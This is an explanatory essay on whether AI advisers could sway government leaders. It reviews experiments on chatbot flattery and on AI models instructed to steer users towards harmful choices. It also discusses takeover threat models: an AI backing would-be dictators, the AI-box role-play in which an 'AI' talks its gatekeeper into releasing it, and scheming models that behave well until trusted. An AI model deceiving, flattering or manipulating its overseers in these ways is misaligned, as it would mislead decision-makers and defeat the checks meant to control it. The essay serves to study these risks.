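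Many of the cases in which the AI backed down involved one question. If a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half the size it will be on day ten? The answer is day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it gave up in 54% of conversations, presumably because a user can expose the mistake with simple arithmetic. Few claims in a health plan are that easy to disprove. In the fourth experiment, which left out the sourdough question, GPT-5 never explicitly backed down in 702 conversations, so users could not judge from its persistence whether its advice was good.

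### When ordinary advice helps

The experiments so far mostly used an AI instructed to mislead people or win an argument. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested conditions much closer to everyday use and got a more encouraging result. They took 30 standard decision problems from economics and related fields, such as how to divide an investment, how much money to give a stranger, or what a stock market will do. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten of these, with money at stake. After reading a problem, participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more flattering.

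The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and was more agreeable than critical in all 30 problems. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that talking to the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

The chatbot instead brought people who had started with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. This effect was statistically clear in 10 of the 30 problems, and the chatbot clearly pushed people further apart in only one. On problems with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, about enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Apparently, even a one-sided conversation gave people enough new information to make them reconsider.

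The more flattering chatbot weakened this benefit but didn't leave people more extreme than those who had decided alone. Its users also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which is somewhat reassuring because early users had liked GPT-4o's flattering update. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found that its level of flattery was typical.

These results weaken the fear that a flattering chatbot will usually harden a leader's bad idea, though they don't rule it out for a leader who has already made up his mind, as Krafton's chief executive had. The results also show little about whether people can detect a bad adviser, because this chatbot wasn't set up to mislead anyone. Participants let it move them away from their first impressions, which helped them because its information was mostly sound. Sabour's participants were similarly open to influence.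 In the financial decisions, the neutral assistant moved them to the best option in 32% of cases, but they moved to harmful options when the assistant had a hidden aim.

### The price of stubbornness

People who can't tell good advice from bad could protect themselves by changing their minds less, but an experiment with tournament chess players in Lebanon shows that this has a drawback. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked 102 players to choose from four answers about who was winning in various positions and by how much. The players then saw another person's answers and could revise their own. One adviser was an International Master, stronger than any of the players, who got 75% right. The other played only for fun and got 15% right, which is worse than guessing.

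The master's advice raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points in both halves of the players, from 41% to 51% among the stronger half and from 33% to 43% among the weaker half. If they had followed the master whenever it made sense to, the stronger players would have gained 22 points and the weaker ones 30. When players disagreed with advice they knew came from a highly rated player, they still kept their own answer about half the time, even though one correct answer could earn them $10.

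The same stubbornness helped players when the adviser was bad. If they had copied all of his answers, they would have been right 15% of the time. After seeing his answers, the stronger players were right 38% of the time and the weaker ones 26%, only slightly worse than before. When the researchers didn't tell players which adviser they had, they found no evidence that players could distinguish good advice from bad.

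These figures give a rough idea of when it is better to resist advice. Suppose a player doesn't know which adviser is speaking and can either copy every answer or behave as these players did. Copying would give the stronger players a better result unless the bad adviser turned up more than about half the time. For the weaker players, the threshold is about three quarters. The less a player knew, the more they lost by ignoring advice. By the same logic, a minister new to health policy has the most to gain from a good AI adviser and the most to lose by ignoring it.

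Chess players may also be unusually attached to their own judgement of a position, and the advisers gave them answers without any argument. Students in Jones's third experiment resisted such answers too. A one-line recommendation from the AI changed the minds of 17% of students, while a conversation changed the minds of 42%. A minister who ignores a consultant's one-page verdict might therefore be much more easily persuaded by an AI that answers every objection she raises.

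### Conditions for good judgement

Feedback is most useful when it comes soon and from a source other than the adviser. A minister can get this kind of feedback on a forecast of next month's hospital admissions. Officials could record every such forecast, check the result on a fixed date and score each subject separately, since an AI that predicts admissions well may be unreliable on contracts. She could not learn soon enough in this way whether a ten-year plan was sound.

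Checking AI advice also becomes dull when the AI is rarely wrong. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 AI briefings a year. If one in ten contains a serious error, he finds about two a week and stays alert. If only one in 1,000 does, he may go a year without finding any, and he will probably be skimming when one arrives. His department could add a few briefings with deliberate errors to test whether he catches them.

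Confidence is a better guide when it comes from experience that could have proved the person wrong. A manager who has scheduled operations for twenty years has seen thousands of schedules succeed or fail, but a minister may feel just as sure after three months in the job. She could write down her own estimate and her reason for it before she opens the AI's briefing. If she then changes her mind, she can ask which new fact changed it and have somebody check it. If she can't name one, she may have responded to the AI's fluency or praise.

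That check has to happen outside the conversation. Randazzo and colleagues also recommend this, and suggest using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's work. An official might phone a hospital that already uses the scheduling platform and ask what it cost and whether surgeons can still overrule it. The answer is much less useful if the AI suggested which hospital to phone.

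## Whether powerful people are harder to sway

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers, and none had the power to make decisions such as reorganising a health service. Researchers seldom get to experiment on ministers, so the nearest evidence comes from people who resemble them in some way, such as future officers, executives, mid-level officials, and students whom psychologists have briefly made to feel powerful.

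### Cadets and aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Both groups were about 22 years old on average and had attended university. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. A helper then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer. The researchers described the helper as an AI or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

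On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, about 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets followed its advice, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they report 516 such trials for the cadets, who had only about 519 easy trials with an AI helper. If the count included nearly every trial, many people who "rejected" correct advice had simply been right from the start.

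Refusing good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

The most encouraging result is that the cadets changed their answers more often when the helper was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the helper was an AI or a person hardly mattered to them. The public made almost no distinction on either count.

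Training may explain this, since West Point teaches cadets about AI and they expect to use it in combat. But the difference may also come from timing, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in May 2025, when chatbots were already familiar. The cadets were also volunteers from a single course, and none of them commands anyone yet. Most importantly, people taking the test could find the right answer in the picture of the aircraft, but a leader can't find the right answer just by looking at a ten-year health plan.

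### Soldiers, experts and war games

Serving soldiers seem wary of AI too. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They were reluctant to follow it, especially when a strike threatened heavy civilian harm. Explanations made them less reluctant and more thoughtful about its recommendations, a better effect than explanations had on the people who screened health innovations.

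Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprinted the paper's summary, and one reader wondered whether soldiers behave the same way when nobody is studying them. The paper mentions reports that Israeli operators approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Either way, the volume of targets put pressure on reviewers. The system had identified more than 37,000 in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign, and one officer spending ten minutes on each would need about three working years to review them.

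Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, found similar caution among American national security experts, who were less willing to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This distrust doesn't necessarily protect against manipulation, because an AI adviser steering a government towards inaction would benefit from it.

War games more closely resemble the conditions in which leaders make decisions. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) presented a group of experts with a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They did not trust its advice automatically, and weighed it against that of the other people in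 the room.

The same workshop also produced a more pessimistic forecast. One expert compared having the AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh thought analysts might hesitate to contradict a system with that kind of reputation, particularly when time was short. Nobody in the exercise received advice from a working AI, so it shows what experienced people would ask about one, but not whether they would resist its advice.

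Other games have compared people's choices with AI's without testing whether AI can influence people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in December 2023 in which the human team was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were more defensive. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave language models and 214 national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. An adviser can change a decision only if it would have chosen differently from the person it advises, so these comparisons show where AI could have influence, but they don't measure that influence.

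### Executives and one share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested people who do hold authority. They showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT on their own.

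*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' new forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' new forecasts proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users had also become more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

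Forecasts of one stock over one month are very weak evidence of accuracy. The 300 forecasts were all of the same number, so they are closer to one test than to 300. If Nvidia's shares had soared that month, the same $5.11 would probably have looked wise, and the executives who had talked to colleagues would have looked timid.

The growth in optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the price did next. But it may be specific to a chart that had been climbing and a version of ChatGPT without current market data. Conlon and Schwardmann studied a much wider set of decisions and found that an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together on average. The executives' results do show that people of high rank can still be swayed by a confident answer.

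### What power does to advice-taking

Psychologists measure how much people use advice by how far their estimates move towards it. If a minister thinks a project will cost £100 million, an adviser says £140 million and she settles on £110 million, she has given the advice a weight of 25%.

In a 2011 study by See, Morrison and colleagues, *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Afterwards they saw another person's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar. Those who had recalled having power gave this advice a weight of 19%, compared with 28% for those who had recalled lacking it and 26% for those who had written about meals. Those who had recalled having power were also more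 confident in their first estimates, which were no better than the other groups'.

In a survey of 208 professionals about to start a business degree, those with more authority at work also took slightly less advice, according to their colleagues. It is less certain that taking less advice made anyone's judgement worse. In another experiment, the students who felt powerful ended up with larger errors, but the difference could be due to chance.

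*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported much bigger effects, even when the adviser was an expert in the top 5% for accuracy. Students who had recalled having power completely ignored the expert's advice in 56% of their judgements, compared with 7% for those who had recalled lacking power. The powerful students seemed to treat an expert as a rival, and they listened to experts again once the researchers had made them feel cooperative. These results need some caution because Harvard has found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The smaller effects that See and colleagues found deserve more weight, since they come from a separate team.

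If power makes people stubborn, it should protect them from a bad AI adviser and also keep them from benefiting from a good one, as stubbornness did for the chess players in Lebanon. But every participant in these experiments had made an estimate before receiving advice, while a minister who has never thought about scheduling platforms has no estimate to defend. The advisers also gave only numbers, without arguments for them.

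A sense of rivalry might not protect her either. An AI isn't after her job, and the AI in the waiting-list plan presented its proposal as building on her own speech. If powerful people resist experts because they feel competitive, that kind of flattery could remove the resistance.

### How officials read evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people who work on policy, mostly from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About 84 were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies and development banks.

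Respondents guessed how much an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment and how likely each possible effect was. They then saw new results, one of which was two percentage points better or worse than they had expected. Some results came with wide margins of error, some with narrow ones and some with none.

Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did, and were more certain of them despite knowing less about such programmes. All three groups changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad, and gave too little weight to margins of error. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, such as nearly 5.5 points instead of 5. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the groups in the strength of these biases, but the study included so few policymakers that they could have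 missed one.

An AI adviser could take advantage of both habits by leading with small studies that happened to find large benefits. An easy way for a minister to partly guard against this would be to ask for the number of participants beside every result. Respondents were better at judging uncertain results when they saw that number instead of the margin of error.

Most research on legislators has not examined whether they are harder to sway than other people. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), for example, tested how six models reasoned about real Romanian bills, not how members of parliament responded to the models.

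### Practice, time and targeting

Ministers may be better prepared than any of these groups, because they spend their days with lobbyists, officials and colleagues who all want something, and believing the wrong one can end their careers. But this experience mostly teaches them to guess whether a person is motivated by ambition, money or loyalty, and a chatbot gives few clues of that kind. The cadets' question, how thoroughly somebody has tested the adviser, would be more useful.

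Ministers are also short of time. One who makes thirty decisions a week and has ten hours for reading can spend twenty minutes reading about each. People who depend on her seldom tell her she is wrong, so a flattering AI may not seem odd to her. Manipulating her is also worth far more effort than manipulating a survey participant.

An AI adviser that keeps trying could eventually mislead even someone who is hard to mislead. Suppose an attempt works 10% of the time on an ordinary person but only 2% of the time on a minister. An adviser that made one attempt a week would still have about a 65% chance of misleading her at least once in a year. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the adviser. A minister who catches three slanted briefings ought to replace it, and whether she catches them depends largely on the people around her.

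### The checks around a leader

Staff are the first check, and they catch practical mistakes, such as a plan that needs the same anaesthetist in two places. But AI can also reach a minister who has never used a chatbot through their staff. Senior policymakers often have no time to read research and, as Vivalt and Coville point out, may rely on briefings from officials. If the officials who draft and check a briefing use the same model, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) warns that AI-written text may not reflect what its supposed author intended.

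Tost, Gino and Larrick found in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* that formal leaders who felt powerful dominated discussion, which made their teams communicate less and perform worse. A minister who dominates discussion may not hear from the official who has spotted the missing exit clause.

Lawyers catch a different failure, in which people want something so much that they stop asking whether they are allowed to do it. Krafton's lawyers caught it, but the company's chief executive turned to ChatGPT. An AI can weaken this check by being available as a second opinion, and would weaken it further if the lawyers used the same system to assess a plan it had written. Legal review also would not have stopped the waiting-list plan, because nothing in it was illegal.

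A cabinet is better placed to catch overconfidence and the narrow view of a single department. The executives who talked to peers became more cautious, and a finance minister has good reason to ask why a £60 million platform now costs £150 million. That question may never come up if both ministers have been briefed by the same AI system. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that an AI is likely to reflect the assumptions of whoever builds it, so the department that owns the best one could gain influence over the others. A finance ministry with a separate system, and its own staff to question it, would preserve some useful disagreement.

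Political rivals look for faults that allies would rather not see, and they can still do so when both sides use the same AI. South Korea's opposition got useful answers from Gemini, which the president had quoted in his own defence. That worked because Gemini, as far as anyone knows, had no hidden aim in the dispute. A system that did have one could leave the same fact out of its answers to both sides. Rivals also can't attack a plan unless they know it exists.

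Courts can force a leader to give reasons and produce documents, which exposes decisions that rest on a pretext. But courts are slow, and the ruling against Krafton came eight months after the dismissals. The court could still reinstate the studio's chief executive, but no court can reverse a war. If judges' clerks or the lawyers on both sides relied on the same AI to summarise thousands of pages, the judge might never see what it left out.

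Journalists can uncover what a government has hidden or never wanted to find out, such as what the platform cost elsewhere. They are less likely to do so if they let the minister's AI choose their sources.

A shared AI system can weaken a set of checks much more than it weakens any single check. Suppose there are six checks, and each catches half of all harmful plans. If they work independently, fewer than 2% of harmful plans get past all six. Now suppose everyone starts from the same AI's summary, and the summary hides the flaw in 20% of harmful plans. About 21% then get through, and adding a seventh check would lower that by less than one percentage point. Having one of the six work from the original documents would help far more.

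Secrecy removes some checks. Trump's questions to Grok about Venezuela became public only nine months after American forces seized Maduro, so courts, opponents and reporters could not object to that use of AI beforehand. Only the staff, lawyers and colleagues a president chooses to consult could have objected, and they are the people most likely to use the same AI as the president.

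## How far comparisons with human influence hold

Presidents relied on a few trusted staff long before AI, and some of those staff misled them. People on both sides of the debate argue from human cases like this because nobody has yet seen a far more capable AI advise a government. Sceptics of the risk point to governments that have survived biased experts, while those who fear AI advisers point to dictators and cult leaders. A comparison helps only if the cause of the human outcome would also be present with an AI.

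### Biased experts

The sceptical commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* expects AI systems to be in much the same position as human technical advisers, who are often "quite misaligned" because they exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases. Politicians trust some of these advisers too much and others too little. The advisers have a fair amount of influence, but the commenter wouldn't call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expects the same of AI advisers, unless leaders have to defer to them on a massive scale.

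Rushing gave two reasons why human advisers have done limited damage. They reach few decision-makers, and leaders still think for themselves, including by asking what an adviser stands to gain and talking to people who disagree. Rushing expects a strong AI to reach more leaders and to summarise the documents and conversations they might use to judge its advice. The incentives to let it do this would keep growing. It might also be at least as good as the leaders at making decisions.

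The number of leaders an adviser reaches matters even if the adviser has no hidden aim. Suppose 25 departments each get a cost estimate for a project of the same size, and each estimate is typically 20% too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, many cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by 4%. If all 25 use one AI that makes the same error every time, the total is wrong by 20%.

Rushing's second reason describes something less clearly new. Chiefs of staff have long decided which papers reach a leader and advised on what to do about them. But a chief of staff serves one leader, and rivals can sometimes reach that leader directly.

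The commenter's claim also covers only democracies. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology suffered for decades because scientists who objected risked prison. Democracies have survived bad advisers partly because other people could safely contradict them. The comparison is therefore reassuring for a government whose critics have their own sources of information, but much less reassuring for one where everybody reads the same AI's summaries.

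### Dictators and cult leaders

The essay about an AI that backs many human allies argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte all took control of a country, an AI should be able to do it by finding suitable people and helping them. The writer was answering a friend who thought power works like an efficient market. In the friend's view, people notice when someone is gaining power and push back, whereas a computer can be working normally one minute and hacked the next.

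The author accepts that other people constrained these dictators, but thinks they still had enough power for an AI's purposes, since Stalin could get an atomic bomb built. Luck only partly explains their rise. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait, perhaps for the unemployment that AI might cause. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such deliberate ambition is rare in the general population but much more common among dictators, which suggests that it helped them gain power.

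Unusual ambition probably helped dictators gain power, but looking only at those who succeeded makes success seem more likely than it was. Suppose one political activist in 1,000 has such ambition, half of all dictators had it, and one activist in ten million becomes a dictator. Ambition then makes success about 1,000 times as likely, but an ambitious activist still has only a one in 20,000 chance. An AI that backed 200 such people would have about a 1% chance of at least one success. It would need to back nearly 14,000 for a 50% chance, assuming that one person's success didn't affect another's. An AI could improve these odds by choosing well and giving good advice, but the history of dictators doesn't show by how much.

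An AI's allies would compete with other ambitious people, and sometimes with each other. As the author acknowledges, it is hard even for religions to win over adults, and they have grown mostly in other ways, such as through high birth rates and conquest. The author thinks it would be easier for an AI, because people are more easily persuaded to follow a god that answers prayers.

An ally who wins power may also stop listening to those who helped them. Germany helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917 to weaken an enemy. It got the peace it wanted the following year, but it couldn't control the new Russian government. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI adviser might also need to influence only one decision.

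A different question is whether an AI could combine the talents of many persuaders, such as cult leaders. One argument in online discussions is that no great persuader can win over everyone, but most people are susceptible to somebody. Suppose 20 persuaders can each win over 10% of people. An AI with all their skills could win over 88% if susceptibility to one persuader were unrelated to susceptibility to the others, but only 10% if the same people fell for all 20.

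Some of those skills also depend on who is speaking. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, and some of them left it. A chatbot could repeat everything he said without having the same effect, because his friendship was itself evidence against their beliefs.

### The crowd that persuaded one man

In 2025 a newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, tested how well a crowd could persuade him. He opened a market and promised to try very hard to resolve it as "no". Users could try almost anything except violence or crime to make him choose "yes". He later said that at the start he would probably have given himself an 80% chance of holding out.

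A couple of hundred people traded in the market. Some threatened to give the writer bad ratings or to eat large amounts of meat to annoy vegans, and one threatened to cut off his own toes. The most persistent, Tony, used AI to help write daily messages that alternated between aggressive and friendly, and searched the writer's posts for personal details to mention. When the two men later met, Tony turned out to be pleasant. His side bet with his son became one of the most persuasive things about his case. In the last hours, several users pledged money to charity, and donations eventually came to about $4,000. The writer chose "yes", though he thought about half of the money might have gone to charity anyway.

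His main conclusion was that persuasion is "thermostatic". The harder one side pushed him, the harder the other side pushed back, much as a thermostat turns the heating down when a room gets warm. If he is right, an AI that floods the public with propaganda will provoke a response. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) had similarly forecast that AI tools for persuasion would improve slowly and defences would improve too, so public reasoning would get worse, but not massively.

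One reader objected that peer pressure draws in more pressure instead of provoking resistance. When one person at a party urges a friend to drink, others join in, and soon the whole group is chanting. If a push provokes an opposing push 80% as strong, only a fifth of the original pressure is left. But if each person who pushes brings in 0.8 of another person on average, the total pressure grows to five times the first person's push (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). Many adverts provoke neither reaction because people ignore them.

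Bribery doesn't fit the thermostat comparison well either. The writer pointed out that both sides could offer bribes, but rival bribes don't cancel out as rival arguments might, because the man being bribed could accept the better offer. The reader also thought that a result anyone could buy for $4,000 showed more about his price than about persuasion in general.

The market also included opponents who would lose their bets if he gave in, and who could read much of what the other side was telling him. A minister who publishes a hospital plan will hear objections from surgeons and the opposition, but she won't hear them about a private briefing, at least until she acts on it.

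The writer also concluded that AI was not yet superhuman at persuasion. The 2026 experiments with champion debaters have made that conclusion out of date for short text conversations. But by persuasion he meant getting people to do what they had firmly decided not to do, which is harder than shifting an opinion.

### An AI that talks its way out

Yudkowsky tried this in 2002 in a role-play now usually called the AI-box experiment. He wanted to answer people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe if it could only exchange text with its makers. He played the AI, and his opponent played a gatekeeper who could release it. They typed to each other privately for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay them $10 in the first game or $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more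 games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could win. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

These games suggest that words alone can sometimes make people do what they had resolved not to do. But three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The players also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can study what worked. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

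After the second game he wrote rules for future ones, which remove most of the protection a minister would have. The gatekeeper decides alone, and can't consult real friends or make the AI face a committee. The person playing the AI also supplies the results of any test, so if the gatekeeper says that the AI's cancer cure killed the patients, that counts only if the AI player agrees. A minister is in the same position if she learns the results of a hospital trial only from her AI's summary and nobody phones the hospital to check.

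In other ways the game is harder for the AI than advising a minister. The gatekeeper knows which request to refuse, while the minister doesn't know which of ten reasonable steps, if any, will cause trouble. The AI player also can't offer real bribes or win by a trick.

In the online forum discussion *The AI Box Experiment*, Arenamontanus offers real prisoners as a counterexample. Many presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. The prison system can check guards' decisions and punish disloyal guards, and a system can be much harder to convince than one person. But guards lose little by ignoring a prisoner's arguments, whereas a government has to listen to its AI adviser to get any use from it.

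Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers too. Whether a committee helps depends on its voting rule and how easily its members give in. Suppose each of five members gives in 60% of the time, as his opponents did, and they decide independently. If all five must agree to release the AI, it gets out only 8% of the time. If a majority is enough, it gets out 68% of the time, more often than with a single gatekeeper. If each member gives in only 20% of the time, a majority vote cuts the risk to about 6%. A majority vote in a cabinet therefore protects a country only if most ministers would have resisted on their own.

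### The child who has to hire an adult

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make a parent's decisions, such as when to go to the dentist. The child sees no CVs or references and has to invent a test for the candidates.

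An eight-year-old who has to choose a chief executive for a company may face three kinds of applicant. Saints really want to help, Sycophants will do whatever pleases the child now, regardless of the consequences, and Schemers want the company's wealth and power for themselves. The child could choose the applicant with the most convincing plan, but can't tell which plans are good. Choosing whoever makes the same decisions as the child might produce a chief executive with the judgement of an eight-year-old. A trial period doesn't solve the problem either, because a Schemer can behave well until it ends.

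The child represents the people training a powerful AI, and the hiring process represents the training. Developers mostly select a model by how it behaves, because they understand little of what happens inside it. Cotra calls this "not a perfect analogy". The comparison explains how a government could end up with a bad adviser, but not how that adviser would persuade anyone.

The comparison also assumes that the child is outmatched in everything, is alone, and has to hire someone. A health minister knows a lot about her own hospitals, has officials to consult, and can usually keep the present system. She would be much more like the child if nobody in her department could understand the AI's plans and rejecting them had become dangerous.

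Training an AI also differs from choosing among adults whose characters are already formed, because developers can change a model and test it again. Optimists in Cotra's account think that rewarding honesty where people can check it may make a model honest elsewhere too. They also hope to reward AI systems for exposing each other. Pessimists reply that Schemers wouldn't care about the rewards and, once they were collectively stronger than people, would do better by cooperating with each other. Some people think the three characters are too human, because a model may have no long-term goals at all.

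Of the three comparisons, the one with sycophants has the most support so far. A mild example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o that made the model more flattering, which passed the company's tests without any secret plan to evade them.

*High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses the same story but points out a limit on every human comparison. As far as anyone knows, nothing vastly more capable than humans has ever existed. Human cases are therefore some guide to an AI somewhat better than the best human advisers, but much less of a guide to one that is far better.

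### Where an AI adviser differs from a human one

One AI's bias is more dangerous than one person's because copies of the AI can influence thousands of offices at once. As *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points out, the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be constantly vigilant. But having many copies also makes the bias easier to detect. If each lie has a 1% chance of exposure, an aide who tells one will almost certainly get away with it. If 200 copies tell one lie each, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be exposed, which should make every office suspicious. Officials can also ask an AI the same question a thousand times in different words, which no human adviser would tolerate. These advantages are useful only if departments share what they find.

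An AI with a good memory can influence people more easily because it can record every argument that has worked on a minister. Copies that share a memory can also keep their stories consistent. But officials can read or delete an AI's stored records, which they can't do with an aide's memories. An AI that starts each conversation afresh would struggle to carry out a plan lasting more than a year without leaving notes that somebody might discover.

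Speed helps an AI most when the leader lets it control how fast the discussion moves. It can answer an objection before her officials have found the relevant file. But a rival AI can check that answer just as quickly, and the AI in the debating experiments lost its lead when it had to wait and write less. A minister can set similar limits on an AI advising her about a hospital plan, though perhaps not during an attack.

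An AI could be harder to contradict than a human adviser because it might read every department's files, while each official knows only one department's. But it learns only what people let it see, whereas an aide also picks up gossip in the corridor. A department could give an AI that plans surgery access to its hospital data but not to the minister's messages.

Accountability is mostly a reason to trust human advisers over AI. An aide who lies risks losing their job, their reputation or, in serious cases, their freedom, but these threats do little to deter an AI. After police relied on the football match that an AI had invented, the police chief resigned. Such consequences give people who use AI a reason to check its output.

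Developers have options that no employer has. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that officials who notice a lie could report it to the developer, who could then train the model to stop. This might be easier than changing the minds of the politicians who believed the lie. The essay also suggests offering AI systems deals that reward them for reporting their own lies. Retraining works only if somebody notices the lie, and a deal works only if the developer can credibly offer something the AI wants.

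### How people treat machine advice

People may also respond differently to the same advice if it comes from a machine. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, tested this with 262 people recruited through Waseda University in Tokyo. Each game used a virtual pot that was either blue, with three blue balls and two red ones, or red, with three red balls and two blue ones. In every round an adviser drew three balls, returning each to the pot, and told a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser then guessed the pot's colour, and each correct guess raised their chance of winning a cash prize.

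The pot stayed the same for ten or twenty rounds, so an adviser could learn more as the game went on. But some advisers did better whenever the guesser chose one particular colour, whether or not it was right. Guessers knew only that the chance of having an unbiased adviser was 50%, 80% or 100%.

A guesser with no other information should always follow the advice. Even if half of all advisers are biased, an accurate report of the first three balls makes the first hint right about 57% of the time. Guessers who knew that their human adviser might be biased followed only about 75% of the hints. They were less likely to follow an adviser who had just switched colours or who kept repeating the same colour. Kamijo and colleagues think the guessers took switching as a sign of ignorance and repetition as a sign of bias.

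Guessers followed computer advisers about 6 percentage points more often than human advisers overall, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was largest when the adviser was biased, at about 15 points. Guessers were also much less suspicious of repetition from a computer. Each further repetition cut the odds that they would follow the hint by about 6%, compared with 22% for a human adviser. A change of colour cut the odds by more than half, and by about the same amount for both kinds of adviser.

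The guessers did no worse on average by trusting a biased computer, because its hints were right half the time, as often as a blind guess would be. A minister who trusted a biased AI could lose much more. If an aide recommended the same supplier every month, she might wonder what he was getting out of it, but an AI that did the same might just seem consistent.

The computers in the experiment were much simpler than a language model. They followed fixed rules and were programmed to make mistakes 10% of the time, and the guessers knew this. Nobody can describe a language model to a minister that precisely. The unbiased computers also used all the balls they had drawn, while human advisers relied mainly on the latest three, so some of the extra trust in computers was deserved. Games with possibly biased computers lasted twice as long as those with possibly biased humans, which makes the comparison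 less exact.

Other evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 had more influence than the human advisers, but those advisers had no special knowledge. The West Point cadets treated AI and human helpers much the same, and Israeli soldiers were reluctant to follow an AI targeting system. Whether people trust a machine more than a person probably depends on the task, the stakes and what they know about the machine.

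Some guessers with human advisers could also draw one ball of their own in each round. Kamijo and colleagues found that these guessers followed fewer wrong hints and were no less accurate, although in theory drawing their own balls could have disrupted communication and left them worse off. One ball pointed to the right pot only 60% of the time, but after several rounds the guessers had enough evidence to reject some bad advice.
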